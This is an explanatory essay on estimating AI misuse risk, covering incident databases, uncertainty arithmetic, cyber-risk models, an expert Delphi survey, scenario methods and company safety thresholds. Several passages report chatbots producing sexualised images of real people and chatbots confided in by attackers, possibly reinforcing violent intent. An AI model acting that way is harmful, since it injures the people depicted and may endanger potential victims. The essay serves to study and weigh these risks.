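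Some of the correct predictions were fairly easy to make. "Fake audio and video" was unlikely to be wrong, because the category covers so many crimes and the technology already existed. Even so, Caldwell and colleagues gave examples of calls to elderly parents, requests for access to secure systems, and fake speeches by public figures, but did not mention sexual images of real people. In early 2026, by one estimate that Booth cites, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

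Neither group described people confiding in a chatbot for weeks or months before an attack. Brundage and colleagues suggested that chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations, but they were thinking of criminals who would use chatbots to deceive their victims. In several recent attacks, the attacker confided in an ordinary chatbot that millions of people use.

The 2019 workshop's method of assessing crimes may have made this harder to foresee. Participants worried most about crimes that could reach many victims at once, and they ranked AI-assisted stalking low because each stalker targets one person. But a chatbot can hold millions of private conversations at the same time, so the total effect could be large even if only a tiny fraction of the people it influences become violent.

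### What a rising count of incidents shows

Researchers can also track AI misuse through incident databases. Booth explains that the best-known one, the AI Incident Database, relies on people to submit news reports of harm involving AI, and combines reports of the same event into one entry. The number of incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the database recorded more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022.

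The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated system described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then examine about 1,000 AI-related events a day and discard nearly all of them. The remaining events include incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Both categories cover much more than violence, including breaches of copyright.

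According to the World Internet Conference, the OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. That is an increase from about seven a day to 13, and then to 19. The World Internet Conference warns that this does not mean actual incidents grew at the same rate. Leaving hazards aside, the count depends on three things:

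recorded incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that enter the record

If people use AI 50 percent more and the share of incidents that gets recorded grows by 20 percent, the number of recorded incidents rises by 80 percent, even though each use is as safe as before. Wider use means more victims even if AI has become no more dangerous, while better reporting alone adds none. Only an increase in incidents per use shows that AI, or the way people use it, has become more harmful.

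Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older software with language models. It is reclassifying earlier entries the same way, but until it finishes, comparisons between 2024 and later years are unreliable. The monitor can also count an event more than once. It collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD says later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A shooting that leads to years of lawsuits could therefore produce several entries, although the software looks for duplicates.

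Both databases miss many incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents* notes that many never become public and that those in the media are probably only a small subset. According to the AI Incident Database itself, news outlets' political biases, conflicts of interest and ideas about what readers want may affect which incidents they report. The EU's AI Act and a Californian law require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones.

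Changes in the mix of incidents can also mislead. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. If a theme fell from 20 percent of 2,700 reports to 15 percent of 4,600, it would seem to be fading, even though the number of reports on it had risen from 540 to 690.

News-based counts capture deepfakes, which people can see, better than they capture violence or mass social control. AI's part in an attack may emerge only months later, when a court releases the attacker's conversations. A surveillance programme may run for years without an event that a journalist would report. Simon Mylius, a researcher who works on classifying these incidents, told Booth that losses of privacy and other rights are less obvious in individual incidents but add up to significant harm.

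Mylius is working with the AI Incident Database on a way to interpret its data using methods from disease surveillance. Health agencies often track an illness by testing patients the same way at the same clinics every year, so that a change in the count is less likely to come from a change in testing. Police could similarly examine the devices of every mass attacker in a country for chatbot conversations. Researchers would still need to compare the results with the rate of chatbot use among people of the same age and background, and because such attacks are rare, a clear answer might take years.

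## How the risk is estimated without a reliable forecast

Companies and governments have to decide which AI systems to release, buy or restrict, even though nobody can forecast misuse well. Instead, they use mathematical models, surveys of experts, invented scenarios, and rules that take effect when a system passes a certain test.

### How uncertainty multiplies

The chain from intent to harm has five factors. Suppose an analyst knows each of them to within a factor of three either way, so that there is a 90 percent chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. For something like the number of people who want to commit a massacre, that would be impressive. If the errors are independent and lognormal (they form a bell curve when measured in multiples), some of them cancel out, and the product is uncertain by a factor of:

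3^√5 ≈ 12

If all five estimates are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, nothing cancels:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

If the estimate is 100 deaths a year, the true number could then be anywhere from about nine to 1,200 in the first case, and from less than one to 24,000 in the second. Real errors probably fall between these two cases. An analyst who underestimates the next system's abilities will tend to underestimate how often it helps, how often attempts succeed and how much damage they do, but could still be right about how many people want to attack.

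A single published probability is therefore hard to interpret. With a twelvefold uncertainty, "1 percent" means roughly 0.1 to 12 percent, and two analysts who publish 0.5 and 5 percent may not really disagree. Readers also need to know whether the figure is a median or an average. In the independent case, a few very high values pull the average up to about three times the median, so a median of 100 deaths corresponds to an average of about 300.

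Better evidence about one factor reduces the overall uncertainty only modestly. If the analyst learned the exact number of people with intent, for example, the uncertainty would fall from a factor of 12 to a factor of nine. Comparing the risk with and without a safeguard is more reliable than estimating the risk itself. A filter that affects only the chance that the system helps leaves the other four factors unchanged, so they cancel out in the comparison. A company may therefore be fairly sure that the filter halves the harm while having almost no idea how many lives that saves.

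### Modelling cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is one of the first attempts to put numbers on every factor. It covers nine types of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, the researchers first used crime data and case studies to estimate the yearly damage without useful AI. They then estimated how the damage would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. This method avoids predicting when AI will reach a given level, because anyone can test a new system later and look up the corresponding estimate.

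Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine types, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each question, each specialist gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. The specialists then discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again. This one scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight types, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

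To combine the answers, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and calculated the damage, then repeated this many times. Drawing all the values in each run from one expert preserves any link between that expert's errors, since someone who is too pessimistic about one factor may be too pessimistic about the rest.

Expected damage was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Damage from amateur email fraud rose by the largest proportion. Damage appeared to fall in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools might hinder attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the extreme outcomes that raise an average. Part of the apparent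 fall may therefore come from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, and their results show how errors multiply. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. When these estimates were combined, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently having ignored that value.

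The researchers warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the models can help people compare risks and set priorities. That fits the arithmetic above, though the comparisons depend on the accuracy of the estimates, and eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts. The models assume that attackers get past all safeguards and that defenders do not improve, which would make the estimates too high. The researchers also think they may have captured rare, enormous losses poorly, which could make the estimates too low.

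The method would be harder to apply to violence. Cybercrime has many past attacks to study, its harm can be measured in dollars, and benchmarks test the relevant skills. Police also have good figures on shootings and stabbings, but no benchmark measures whether a chatbot will strengthen someone's wish to kill. Lone beginners have carried out practically no biological attacks, so multiplying the past number by any amount of uplift still gives roughly zero. The researchers describe the same difficulty with unskilled hackers attacking a uranium plant, where an analyst would have to invent an absolute number of attackers.

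This method would hardly work for state control, because its models treat each step as a success or a failure, while surveillance is a matter of degree. An analyst could still estimate how many people a police force could watch on a given budget, since prices and error rates can be measured. But whether officials will want to watch them is a political question. Measuring the harm in dollars would also make a cheap and orderly surveillance state look almost harmless.

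### Asking experts

Another approach is to ask experts to estimate the risk directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. 214 people completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

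For each risk they said they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and authoritarian lock-in.

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who claimed knowledge of the subject | 84 | 80 |
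| Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| 95 percent range for that average | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Average chance if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions | 12% | 11% |
| Share of all experts who named it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The ranges show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion, not how much the experts disagreed or how likely the average is to be right. Typical answers centred on "substantial" harm, the middle level, but experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues note that disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record, such as concentration of power.

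The categories also fit violent crime and social control badly. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both lone attackers and national autonomous weapons programmes. Hacking that caused $100 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died, so the 21 percent is not the chance that AI will help someone kill a million people. Attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge, with fewer than 100 casualties, would count only as "substantial".

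"Concentration of power" means that groups with powerful AI gain an unfair share of power and wealth, which could describe a dictator or a very rich company. State surveillance is in a different category, grouped with disinformation, which 22.1 percent of the experts named among their top three concerns. In explaining their ratings for that category, one expert pointed to deaths from disinformation in Ukraine and Russia, while another considered mainly the damage to elections, so averaging their ratings combines answers to different questions.

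The percentages may be too high, because some participants nominated themselves, everyone rated only their own subjects, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records do. Experts have underestimated AI progress, but they could still overestimate how many people will use AI to kill.

Another warning sign is that all 24 risks received more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even with precautions, including the risk of AI systems working less well for some groups of people than for others. When a form offers five levels of harm, people may feel they should give each one some probability.

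The figures also do not give an overall risk. Without extra precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If the 24 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 90 percent or more. If they all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 22 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the overall risk and warn readers not to infer it. Their survey is better evidence of what specialists worry about and where they disagree than of how likely any catastrophe is.

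### Scenarios and insurers

Experts can rate only the dangers that someone has identified. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to identify more. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Analysts who count only past events in effect give the other two groups a probability of zero. Assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible is a similar mistake, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

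Under their proposal, one team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge and price risks, estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost. A coordinating body combines these estimates with evidence from real events and publishes the result, and the team writes another story. In its simplest form, the calculation for each type of event is:

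expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

The precedent is an American terrorism insurance programme, which gives insurers a precise description of a fictional attack and asks what they would lose. Estimating how often such an attack will happen is the harder part of the task, and because the exercise is mainly about losses, it gives little reason to think that underwriters can do it.

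Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This should help with a well-known weakness of scenarios, that details make a story more convincing but less likely. An attack on a particular station on a particular morning is easier to picture than an attack on any station at any time, but it is less probable. They also expect the process to reduce some fears, because underwriters can give an implausible story a very low probability.

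The stories may be more useful than the numbers. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include the points where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. If the same weak point appears in many stories, a government could strengthen it without knowing how likely any of them is.

The argument that this process beats relying on history comes from a mathematical model that assumes people record everything they imagine and never forget it. Real underwriters learn from claims, and there are hardly any for AI catastrophes. Publishing detailed stories could also give attackers ideas, as public warnings about chemical and biological weapons once did for al-Qaida. People also cannot know how many dangers they have missed, however many stories they write.

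The insurance half of the method is of little use for state control. An underwriter can price the loss of a building, but a police database that grows a little every year has no date of loss, and no insurance policy covers people becoming afraid to speak. Writers could still describe how such a database might grow and which court or official could stop it.

### Rules in place of a forecast

AI companies mostly avoid estimating the risk. Their safety frameworks instead set capability thresholds, which require the company to apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a version of this approach by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk and has suggested shutting down models that show dangerous capabilities. His example is a model that could advise a terrorist on chemical or biological weapons as well as a human expert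 could.

Such a rule lets the company decide what to do without knowing how many terrorists there are, and before it has a finished product that it is eager to sell. But whoever sets the threshold still makes an unstated judgement that the risk from anything below it is acceptable.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* criticises these frameworks for measuring capability instead of risk. A company that follows one cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the danger, or whether they are enough. Testing each capability separately also misses combinations. A model that falls just short of the thresholds for both chemistry and hacking might be more dangerous than one that exceeds only one.

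The thresholds do not cover most violence. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets them for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No single shooting or stabbing comes near that, but such killings could add up. If a chatbot with a billion users contributed to one extra killing a year for every ten million users, 100 people would die each year. OpenAI deals with this kind of violence through refusals, account monitoring and referrals to the police.

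OpenAI's framework has no threshold for state surveillance either, and one would be difficult to write because the relevant ability is reading and summarising text, which companies sell to everybody. A useful limit has to specify who may do what to whom, as the EU's bans do and Anthropic's contract terms did before its dispute with the US defence department.

A company can also change its own rules. In discussing how self-regulation can fail, Saeri and colleagues cite a 2026 report in *Time* that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. They argue that when one developer slows down by itself, everyone shares the benefit but only that developer is put at a disadvantage. This is a good reason for governments to set some of the thresholds, though their forecasts would be no better than the companies'.

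### Acting before the evidence is in

The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

A very uncertain estimate can still be good enough for a decision. Suppose a measure would prevent about $100 million of harm, give or take a factor of 12, so the true figure is probably between $8 million and $1.2 billion. Anywhere in that range, the measure is worth taking if it costs $1 million and not worth taking if it costs $5 billion. The decision depends on a better estimate only if the cost also falls within the range.

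The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake could not be corrected later. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, and people who want to dismantle a surveillance system may find that the police are using it to watch them. If the developer delays publication, or a parliament delays approving the system, either can still go ahead later. Delay also keeps useful models from hospitals and researchers, but that harm usually stops once the delay is over.

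Saeri and colleagues go further and call for urgent action, saying that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. But the guidelines they cite come from American agencies that manage dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and study records of past failures, while the 10 percent is an average of opinions. Saeri and colleagues themselves say that the survey's percentages are not calibrated frequencies. Their conclusion would still hold if the number were lower, because even a much smaller chance of a million deaths would justify a cheap precaution.

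The main objection to this kind of precaution is that preparing for speculative dangers draws effort away from present harms. A regulator's staff who spend the year preparing for an AI-designed plague are not helping people who have lost their savings to a scam that used a cloned voice, or whose classmates have made fake sexual images of them. Speculative dangers are also nearly impossible to disprove, so spending on them can continue indefinitely. The Delphi study does not show whether the money would be better spent elsewhere, because it did not cover what each precaution would cost or how well it would work. A less severe risk may deserve more money if the same amount would reduce it further.

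This objection is much stronger for weapons of mass destruction than for the other dangers. People have already died in attacks by chatbot users, although the chatbots' role in the deaths is disputed, and police in Xinjiang have detained people flagged by software. Some measures would also help even if the worst fears are wrong. Specialists who work with people moving towards violence can prevent attacks whether or not a chatbot is involved, and courts that supervise police databases protect people from simple software as well as advanced AI.

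A precaution against one of these dangers can increase the other. For example, a later government could use compulsory scanning of conversations for planned attacks to find its critics. Lawmakers who are unsure how likely such attacks are should be equally unsure who will control the scanning in 20 years.
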